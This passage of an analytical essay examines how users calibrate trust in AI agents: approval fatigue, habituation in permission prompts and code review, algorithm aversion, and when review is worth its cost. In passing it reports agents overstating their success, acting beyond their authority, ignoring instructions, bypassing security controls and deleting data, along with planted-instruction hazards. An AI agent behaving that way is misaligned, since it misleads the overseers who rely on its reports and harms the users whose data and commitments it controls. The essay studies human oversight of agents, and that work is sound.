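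The study also didn't manipulate trust, so an easy video might have raised both trust and willingness to delegate. Lijo manipulated belief about reliability directly, although the reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. It checked business briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. The drafts and time penalties were the same in both conditions, so the stated error rate accounts for the difference. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that a false belief about reliability can sharply reduce checking even when the stakes haven't changed.

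### When the model or the task changes

Maya's 200 clean actions count fully as evidence of the agent's reliability only if she is still using the same agent. Its developer may replace the underlying model while the product keeps its name and appearance. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that users learn over time which outputs to rely on, but this knowledge may no longer apply once the system changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update that made the system worse.

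A simple way to handle the old record is to discount it. Suppose Maya counts each of her 200 clean actions with the old model as a quarter of an observation of the new one. Her belief becomes Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, so she should go back to reviewing until she has seen another 150 clean actions. The right discount depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. The new model may well be better on average, and published test results could justify a lower starting estimate. But Maya learned from her own record where the old model was safe, and the new one may fail in different places. Discounting hardly matters for severe failures, because she would need 50 years to test a model for them, and no model will stay in service that long.

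The same difficulty arises when the task changes but the model doesn't. In the first experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Once the researchers accounted for that earlier estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. They treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants could not have known that the scripted accuracies were unrelated, so some carryover is sensible, though people can easily carry over too much.

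Even a familiar task can become riskier in new surroundings. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, averaged over 16 models, agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs in ordinary surroundings and in 20.0% when several hazards were present, such as planted instructions and faulty apps. The share of runs in which agents overstated their success also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%. A user who relies on the agent's own reports would therefore overestimate its reliability, especially in the settings where it does worst.

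The email that moved Maya's deadline shows why it matters which actions she counts together. Suppose that 190 of her first 200 clean actions were routine replies and ten involved a commitment to a client. Together, the 200 actions are enough for her to stop reviewing. But if she keeps a separate tally for commitments, again starting from Beta(1, 49), her estimate for them is one in 60, or about 1.7%. That is four times the threshold, so she should have kept reviewing those emails. She can't keep dividing her record, though, because each category would have too few actions for her to learn anything from it. It makes sense to separate only those actions where the agent could go wrong in a different way, such as commitments to a client.

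## Habituation and approval fatigue

Maya could also stop checking without learning anything about her agent. Suppose it asks for permission 60 times a day, and by the third week she clicks "yes" before reading the command. Her attention has changed, but she still expects 2% of its actions to fail, and a bad email would upset her as much as ever.

### Three ways to stop paying attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Unlike tiredness, it is specific to that stimulus, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* treats this specificity as the test for habituation. In its example, rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and they responded less and less over half an hour. When the same response began to switch on a light at the rear, they became more active again, which tired rats would not have done.

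Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it can occur without any approval prompts. Maya would be complacent if she let the agent's activity scroll past while she talked to a client. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

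Approval fatigue is careless approval brought on by many requests. Its possible causes include habituation, exhaustion and impatience, and the remedy depends on the cause. A prompt that looks different should help a user who has habituated, but an exhausted user needs fewer prompts or a rest.

Researchers studied these problems long before AI agents existed. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings fell over the week, despite partly recovering overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings on their phones less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In an earlier study that Vance and colleagues review, people saw a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, and only 14%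 noticed immediately when the message changed. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications can also weaken the response to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. An agent's harmless and dangerous requests are harder still to tell apart, because they usually arrive in the same kind of dialog box.

### The experiment with planted commands

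An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides the most direct measurement of how well people check an agent's requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

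Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the command, so fatigue built up during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, or they may not have recognised the danger. They may also not have cared, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code.

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but learning could also produce it. In Lijo's model of checking as a search, if a person is equally likely to find an error in each second, someone who searches for the optimal time catches a share $1 - p^*/p$ of the bad actions. Here $p$ is the failure rate she expects, and $p^*$ is the rate below which checking isn't worth her time. At a catch rate of 17%, $p$ is 1.20 times $p^*$, and at 5% it is 1.05 times $p^*$. The expected failure rate therefore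 only has to fall by about 13% to explain the change. With Maya's starting belief, that takes about seven clean actions.

Checking was probably close to that point for testers who had nothing to lose. On her own code, Maya might expect a failure rate ten times $p^*$, so she should catch 90% of bad actions at first and still catch 80% after 50 clean ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people approve dangerous commands when little is at stake than evidence that their attention wears out. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

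An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests unless we know how many requests deserved refusal. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click reflexively, but fully attentive users could produce the same rate. Suppose 2% of requests are bad and users refuse only bad ones. A user who catches every bad request approves 98% of all requests, while a user who catches 13.6% of the bad ones approves 99.7%.

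Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is evidence against general exhaustion, since an exhausted user would presumably accept plans as readily as commands, and it fits habituation to one kind of prompt. But a plan also gives users more to object to, because it sets out a whole approach in ordinary language, and they may reject it just to ask for a revision.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. The 13.6% for human reviewers is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, but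 it may not apply to people who are protecting their own work.

Anthropic's data from real use only partly address that doubt. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work and still let harmful actions through. But they chose which mode to use, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so the difference is weak evidence that manual approval is worse.

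Reviewers can do much better than 13.6%. In Yan's simulated day, people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the task, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also distinguished between actions, with about 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

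One of Yan's results suggests that the number of prompts isn't the whole explanation either. People who wrote standing rules got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each request individually. The rule writers may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan assigned some of them to their group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

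### Seven months of code review

Reviewing finished code takes longer than answering a permission prompt, which takes seconds, and reviewers leave written comments that researchers can study. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

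Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. Since the study compares people with their own earlier behaviour, the rise can't come from sceptical reviewers dropping out, whereas the rise in Anthropic's auto-approve curve could.

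Reviewers also commented less on specific lines of code, leaving 1.01 such comments per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth, a drop of 22%. Either habituation or well-founded trust could explain this. A reviewer who learns that the code has improved should spend less time looking for faults, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues think the drop favours habituation, but they assume that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more and still inspect just as deeply. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, but either explanation would predict that too.

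General fatigue is unlikely to explain why reviewers in these projects approved a larger share of agent pull requests over time. In January, they approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the rate for human pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. Worn-out reviewers should have become more lenient with human work as well. Reviewers could instead have habituated to agents' work in particular or learned that it had improved. The developers of all four main agents released updates during 2025.

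Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time by including both in a model for each person. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with later dates for 46%. This is some evidence that steady improvement in the agents wasn't the only cause of rising approval. But half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grows as the date advances, so the models can't reliably separate the two. Even if they could, experience could raise approval through learning as well as through habituation.

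A reanalysis from September 2026 weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the language of 10,104 comments from the same reviews. If reviewers had been paying less attention, their comments would probably have become vaguer and more repetitive, but the researchers found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code or requests for concrete changes. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but of about the same quality. They may have written fewer because agents made fewer mistakes, or because they read some pull requests properly and approved others with little scrutiny.

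The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise whether a set of comments came from the later part of a reviewer's history, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but answering "later" every time would have scored 0.71. Even an accurate classifier would only have shown that the comments had changed, perhaps because the project had moved on to different features. The two studies share a lead author and a dataset, so they aren't independent evidence that approval rises with experience.

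### What users say about their own attention

Users describe both learning and inattention, sometimes in the same sentence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had deliberately stopped checking work that mattered little, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

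The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest several reasons why people approve requests less carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another objected to having to click something every ten seconds, and a third said they would read nothing if they had three hours to deliver. The first interviewee describes habituation, while the other two describe interruption and time pressure.

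However, 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they are still more careful with riskier actions, as they should be if they have learned which actions are safe. But the testers failed to stop a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt such self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that systems which adapt to a user's past decisions should not treat repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference. For example, Maya's agent should not infer that she likes it to email strangers if she approved those requests without reading them because of fatigue.

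People also misjudge how well they have checked. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects, which are faults in the agent's code that the standard checks did not reveal. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants with more experience of agents were no better or worse at finding defects, so there was no sign that experience had dulled their attention, though the sample was small. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they caught rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may have helped, but people seem able to check better when they find out what they missed.

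Some users respond to approval prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. We can't tell from the reports how much this setting raises the risk, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

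In 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make a sensible decision. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Maya could read that prompt carefully and still miss the danger. A low catch rate can therefore result from bad prompts even when the reviewer is careful.

### When inattentive review costs more than it saves

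Maya's review is worth its cost only if the failure rate is above $c/(kL)$, as the threshold rule showed. With perfect review, a cost of 20 cents and a loss of 50 dollars per failure, the threshold was 0.4%. If she catches failures only as often as Anthropic's testers did, it becomes

$$\frac{c}{kL} = \frac{0.20}{0.136 \times 50} \approx 2.9\%.$$

She at first expects 2% of actions to fail, so this kind of review isn't worth doing even on the first day. At the late-session catch rate of 5%, it would be worth doing only if she expected more than 8% of actions to fail.

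She still needs a check. The table gives the expected cost per action at a 2% failure rate, assuming that an automated check costs one cent and catches 89% of failures. It excludes the cost of wrongly blocked actions.

| Method | Loss from missed failures | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Inattentive review | $0.86 | $0.20 | $1.06 |
| Attentive review | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
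| Automated check | $0.11 | $0.01 | $0.12 |

Dropping the inattentive review saves six cents per action, but replacing it with a good check saves at least 86 cents, so the case for removing the prompts is weak unless something better replaces them. Which of the two good checks saves more depends on the numbers. For example, an automated check that wrongly blocked many actions could easily cost more than attentive review.

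The six-cent figure also depends on the assumption that an inattentive review costs as much as a careful one. A reflexive click takes a second or two, but the agent has to wait for it and Maya loses her place in what she was doing. If all that costs her less than 13.6 cents, even the poor review is worth keeping. It is also worth keeping for severe risks. Suppose one deletion in a thousand would destroy $50,000 worth of data. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of those destructive deletions saves an average of $6.80 per deletion reviewed.

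Maya's catch rate also depends on what she is reviewing. She may notice a wrong promise to a client more easily than a dangerous shell command. If she caught 59.6% of bad emails, the same rate at which Yan's participants caught overreach, the threshold for email would be about 0.7%, and she should keep reading drafts until she had seen about 100 clean ones.

Asking Maya fewer questions could also improve her reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requests about routine actions use up the attention needed for dangerous ones, so a system that asks five times a day can be safer than one that asks 500 times. Suppose the riskiest tenth of her agent's actions accounts for 80% of the failures, and she reviews only those, carefully. Her total cost is 22 cents per action, only slightly more than if she carefully reviewed everything. But that tenth is hard to identify. Reviewers who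 labelled 125 agent actions for the study agreed only moderately about which were risky. The study's results also come from a model of a reviewer who tires, and it did not test whether real people check better when asked less often.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put more weight on helping the human reviewer. They want developers to slow users down at a few well-chosen points, and organisations to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their proposals are most useful where an automated check can't determine the answer. A check can detect a command that deletes a database, but it may not be able to determine whether Maya is willing to move a deadline.

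Inattention also makes the agent's clean record less informative to Maya. If she catches only 13.6% of problems, 200 actions in which she noticed none should lower her estimate only to about 1.3%. But if she assumes that she caught everything, she will sincerely say that the agent has earned auto-approve.

### How to tell habituation from learning

Habituation can be rational. *Habituation as optimal filtering* models it as an efficient response to predictable signals, and most permission prompts are predictable. Habituation differs from learning because a habituated user responds to how familiar the prompt is, not to how reliable she thinks the agent is. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary either familiarity or perceived reliability while holding the other constant.

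Researchers could change the appearance of the prompts for a random half of users, while keeping the agent and its requests the same. The new design gives no information about the agent's reliability, so users who approve because they have learned that the agent is reliable should go on approving as before. Habituated users should slow down and catch more planted commands, at least for a while. The new design might also be easier to read, so a third group should use it from the start for comparison.

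Researchers could also keep the prompts the same but switch users to an unfamiliar model, telling them truthfully that it has no track record on their kind of work. Users who had learned to trust the old model would likely go back to checking until the new one had built a track record, while habituated users would likely keep clicking through the familiar prompts, even if they intended to check.

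An easier test is to compare how well people review an agent's commands before and after a weekend. They learn nothing about the agent while away from it, so if they catch more of the commands planted to test them on Monday morning than on the previous Friday afternoon, their attention must have faded during the week. This comparison can distinguish learning from inattention, but not habituation from exhaustion, because people recover from both with rest.

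Researchers could also ask users, before some of the prompts, how many of the next 1,000 requests they expect to be bad. If users' estimates stay at 20 while their catch rate falls from 60% to 10%, the drop is not due to anything they learned. If their estimates fall too, researchers can check whether users learned correctly by comparing the estimates with the agent's true failure rate.

For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest looking at defects found after a pull request is accepted, which their data did not include. Accepted changes should contain no more defects than before if reviewers approve more because the code is better, but more if reviewers have stopped reading. An agent that improves fast enough could hide the effect of careless review, so it would be safer to give reviewers pull requests with known, equally hard-to-find defects early and late in the study.

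After the agent's code visibly failed, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants seem to have become alert for a single task and then relaxed. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after the failed task, but in one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Learning can't easily explain such a quick change. If Maya saw a failure at the very start, her estimate of the failure rate would rise from 2% to 3.92%, and one clean action would lower it only to 3.85%. The 11 cases came from only six people, however, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

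## What failures do to the willingness to delegate

Maya's agent has agreed to move a client's deadline without asking her, and she might now stop delegating to it or carry on. One view is that seeing a machine make a single error drives people away from it, even if it performs better than they do. The other is that people who experience an agent's errors learn to catch and repair them, and so keep delegating.

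### Losing confidence after an error

The first view comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it does better than a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some first saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned how far off each one was, while others saw only their own results or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

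People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even this group tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The model missed by 23 percentiles on average, which must have disappointed anyone who believed the instructions' description of it as sophisticated. But participants misjudged how the model compared with them, because their own forecasts missed by 27. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The effect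 looks much weaker in the two studies about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Those studies differed in other ways too, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can presumably overcome the aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge.

Participants had to choose all or nothing, whereas Maya can keep her agent and read its emails before they go out. People seem happier with an imperfect algorithm if they keep some control over it. In the interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* (Knowledge at Wharton), the two researchers describe later work in which people were more willing to use a forecast if they could adjust it slightly.

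### When people can change their minds

Participants in the 2015 studies also chose only once. Studies in which people decide repeatedly have found different results. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients used an algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, but the decrease was smaller than the increase. In a laboratory experiment, feedback moved people towards human judgement when they chose once and towards the algorithm when they chose repeatedly.

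In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Some believed their advice came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert, but both groups received the same numbers. The first advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens. The researchers could not confirm that people turned away from the algorithm more than from the expert. The advice in later rounds was good, and people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's.

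With just over 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small initial aversion. The error also came in the first round, before anyone had come to rely on the advice, whereas Maya had seen six months of good results. But the recovery is consistent with other research. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from a program that was right 70% of the time. They found that aversion to the program fell with experience.

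Aversion to AI also appears to be modest on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to AI is at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. Responses differ widely between contexts. In another meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan describes, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not need personalising. An email to an old client needs personalising, so Maya may forgive a failed test run more readily than a bad reply.

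People can regain confidence only if they keep seeing results. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports on research into the problem that someone who ignores a machine's recommendation may never find out whether it was right. The river forecasters saw the advice in every round, whether or not they used it, so they could watch it improve. A user who abandons an agent after one failure stops seeing its work, so her low opinion of it could last for years even if it improves.

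A second failure may also put people off more than the first. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which tested a robot on construction-style tasks, 90% of people were willing to try again after one failure but only 63% after two. If each failure had put off a tenth of those still willing, 81% would have remained willing after two. The robot's apologies and expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability.

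### Failures people lived through and failures they imagined

The best evidence that people learn to live with AI agents' failures is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers identified 23 types of delegation failure, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. Examples include acting without asking, ignoring an instruction and continuing without making progress. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read about five of these types, with a short scenario for each, and said whether it had ever happened to them.

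Of the 365 ratings, 187 concerned failures the person had experienced, 114 concerned failures they had not experienced but considered plausible, and 64 concerned failures they did not think would happen in their work. On five-point scales, people rated experienced failures 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than plausible ones, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Experienced failures differed from implausible ones in the same directions, although the difference in how easy they were to notice could have been due to chance.

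People who are willing to delegate again may still allow the agent less than before. One participant's agent had gone beyond the fix it was asked to make. The participant discarded all its changes, redid the fix by hand and began reading every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet this person called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate such a task again. That answer counts as continued willingness in the survey, although a usage log might show that the person had become more cautious. The two findings would be compatible, because Mittal and colleagues asked about handing over tasks, not about what the agent may do without permission.

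### Risks known from description and from experience

Mittal and colleagues link their result to the description-experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices. People who read that an option carries a small risk tend to give that risk more weight than people who learn about it by trying the option.

One reason is that rare outcomes often fail to turn up. Suppose that one unreviewed email in 500 costs Maya 200 dollars, while skipping the review saves her 20 cents each time. On average, she loses 40 cents per email to save 20. But the chance of sending 200 emails without a bad one is

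$$0.998^{200} \approx 67\%,$$

so two users in three would have seen only the savings. Someone who had read the true failure rate would know to keep checking. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* describes a similar bias. In the first of its five studies, experienced participants favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

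The gap does not explain the survey result well, however. It concerns how much weight people give to the chance of a bad outcome, but Mittal and colleagues asked how serious the failure was, and everyone in their experienced group had already experienced it. They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that experienced users knew how to deal with the failure. Someone who has never restored a damaged file, for example, may imagine losing a week's work because they don't know that the repair takes ten minutes.

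### Who and what the survey left out

Some people put off by a failure may have stopped using agents, and they would not have taken the survey. Nearly all the participants were heavy users. Their frequency of use averaged 4.73 out of 5, where 5 meant many times a day.

We can estimate how many people would have to be missing. The published estimates imply that willingness to delegate again averaged about 3.4 for experienced failures and 2.6 for plausible ones. If everyone who had quit would have answered 1, the lowest score, their answers would need to make up a share $s$ of all the experienced ratings, where

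$$s = \frac{0.87}{3.4 - 1} \approx 36\%.$$

That seems too high for the failures most people had experienced. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, and it is hard to believe that flattery drives a third of users away. The estimate also favours the dropout explanation, because people who had quit would probably have given low scores to imagined failures too. Dropout could therefore account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The survey shows little about how people react to severe failures, because only five of 17 people had known an agent to bypass a security control and only one of 14 had known one to expose private information.

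A bigger problem is that the two groups rated different events. People who had experienced a type of failure rated their own most recent case, which may have been mild. The others rated a hypothetical scenario, and some of these were dramatic, such as an agent erasing an entire live database. The researchers adjusted for the type of failure, but not for how bad each incident was.

The result about noticing is also flawed because people can report only the failures they noticed. If half of the failures of some type are obvious and half are subtle, and users notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, then 90% of the failures they know about will be obvious. The failures people had experienced would therefore seem easier to notice even if experience had taught them nothing.

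To avoid these problems, researchers could ask new users to rate a set of failures in advance and contact them again later, including those who had quit. If a user had experienced one of the failures, an independent judge could rate how serious it was, and the researchers could check which permissions the user changed.

### Withdrawing one permission and keeping the agent

The OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues provides more direct evidence about permissions. Of the five tasks, students trusted the agent least and most wanted to be asked first on the second, an email to a professor. On the third, a comparison of three internship offers, trust rose from 3.10 to 3.95 out of 5, and the wish to be asked fell from 4.65 to 2.50, slightly below its level in the file search before the email (2.85). If the students had lost confidence in the agent as a whole, they should have wanted more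 control over the third task too.

All 20 students did the tasks in the same order and none skipped the email, so the study cannot rule out that trust in the later tasks would have been even higher without it. Those tasks also called mainly for analysis and planning, so it is unclear whether the students would have let the agent contact someone else.

The students' dissatisfaction was mostly delegation regret. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Telling an agent to send an email does not always mean consenting to whatever it writes. One student had told the agent to send the email but still wanted it to pause first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

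The email's lower quality may have contributed too, since the students rated the agent's success at 3.70 for the email and at least 4.30 for every other task. But they also objected when the output was good and nobody else saw it. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file while planning their schedule, even though the schedule was useful.

None of the students refused to use the agent again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen wanted better previews before the agent acts, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. They were reacting partly to this version of OpenClaw, which sends email without showing it to the user first. They had also used it for less than an hour with a test account, so their regret might fade with practice or grow if real professors were reading the emails.

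Mittal and colleagues' survey also suggests that how people respond depends on the type of failure. Participants whose agents had overstepped their authority tended to change permissions, while those whose agents had misreported their work tended to check more. Participants were least willing to delegate similar tasks again after an agent bypassed a security control, with an average score of 2.14 out of 5. The question covered only similar tasks, so the low score does not show that people would stop using the agent for other tasks.

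### Publicised incidents

Users also hear about failures that happened to other people. Mittal and colleagues built their list of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts published between January 2025 and June 2026, 4,367 of which described at least one failure. The scenario about the erased database is based on such posts. In it, the agent presents a clean-up tool as something the user can run later, then runs a command that deletes everything. The posts contain 276 complaints about agents that took consequential actions without asking and 81 about agents that asked needlessly, though people may be more inclined to post about the first kind.

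These posts are anecdotes about what agents did, and they don't show whether readers changed their permission settings or how long any change lasted. The available usage figures don't establish how publicity changes behaviour either. The share of Claude Code users with a rule allowing some shell commands was still growing in June 2026, so alarming stories had not reversed that trend. But the share might have grown faster without them, and a user who becomes more careful may leave an old rule in place.

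A company with usage logs could study how failures affect willingness to delegate by comparing the settings users chose in the weeks before and after a widely reported case of an agent deleting data. It should look only at settings that people actively changed, and follow the same users until their choices returned to the earlier pattern. It would also need to rule out product changes in the same weeks as a cause, since a developer might well make them in response to the incident.

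A single report of a failure should hardly change a reader's estimate of how often her own agent fails, because she doesn't know how many other sessions went without incident. But she can learn from it that agents can fail this way, and the sensible response is to limit the damage, for example by blocking deletions.

Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. Those who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting instructions or checking more, which Mittal and colleagues consider more pragmatic. That may be true of frequent, minor failures, but changing permissions is safer for rare and severe ones, because people check less well as the number of prompts grows and an agent can disregard a written instruction. Ignored instructions were the second most common type of failure in the Reddit posts, at 13.0%.

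### Maya after the deadline email

In six months at 20 actions a day, Maya's agent has taken about 2,400 actions. If one in 20 involved a commitment to a client, 120 did. Suppose she first expected 2% of actions to fail, held that belief as firmly as before, and would have heard about any other failure. If she counts all the actions together, the deadline email raises her estimate to only 2 in 2,450, or 0.08%. That is well below the 0.4% at which review becomes worthwhile, so she would change nothing. If she counts commitments separately, her estimate for them is 2 in 170, or 1.2%. That is three times the threshold, so she should review commitments and leave everything else as it is.

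How she takes back control affects whether she will delegate again. If the agent keeps drafting these emails and she approves them, she needs about 330 more clean drafts to lower her estimate to 0.4%. At one a day, that takes about 11 months. If she writes the emails herself, she learns nothing more about how the agent would have handled them, and her estimate stays at 1.2%.

This calculation counts the email as an ordinary failure that costs 50 dollars. But the new date was feasible, so the email may have done no harm beyond taking the decision away from her. If deciding for herself is worth more to her than the 20 cents' worth of attention a review takes, she should review commitments no matter how reliable the agent becomes.

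Her settings may not let her express this preference. A rule that makes the agent ask before every client email is easy to write, but one that distinguishes a reply that moves a deadline from a reply that confirms it is much harder. She could instead tell the agent in writing to ask about dates, though it might ignore the instruction. If she chooses the broad rule, she may end up approving every email without reading it. Her settings will also be stricter than she wants, and her log will look like that of someone who no longer trusts the agent with clients at all.

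## Dependence, lost skill and changed values

Maya can take her client emails back only if she can still write them well and has the time. After six months of delegating, she may have neither the skill nor the time, or she may no longer want them back. In each case, her preference has changed partly because she delegated.

### Four ways to stop doing a job

Take a weekly repair to Maya's booking software. Let $D$ be what it costs her to do the job herself, $A$ the full cost of leaving it to the agent, including review and expected failures, and $w$ what doing it personally is worth to her. Count all three in units worth what one minute of her time is worth at the start. She does the job herself when

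$$D < A + w.$$

At first $D$ is 60, $A$ is 40 (half of it her own time spent on review) and $w$ is 30, so she does it herself. Any of four changes would make her delegate:

| Change | New value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that the agent is more reliable | $A = 25$ | 60 > 55 |
| She loses skill, so the job takes longer | $D = 100$ | 100 > 70 |
| She takes on more clients, so each hour is worth half as much again to her | $D = 90$, $A = 50$ | 90 > 80 |
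| She stops caring about doing it herself | $w = 10$ | 60 > 50 |

We can call Maya dependent if she delegates only because delegating has made it harder for her to do the job herself. This is the case if she has lost skill or filled her week with new clients, because she would take the job back if she regained her old skill and workload. If her beliefs or values have changed, she would keep delegating even then, so she isn't dependent in this sense.

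Losing skill can also make a user worse at checking the agent's work. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions fail, each failure costs $50 and each review costs 20 cents. Reviewing saves money only if she catches more than 40% of failures. If her catch rate falls from 60% to 30% because she can no longer follow the code, she should stop reviewing. Her log will then look as if she had come to trust the agent.

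### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

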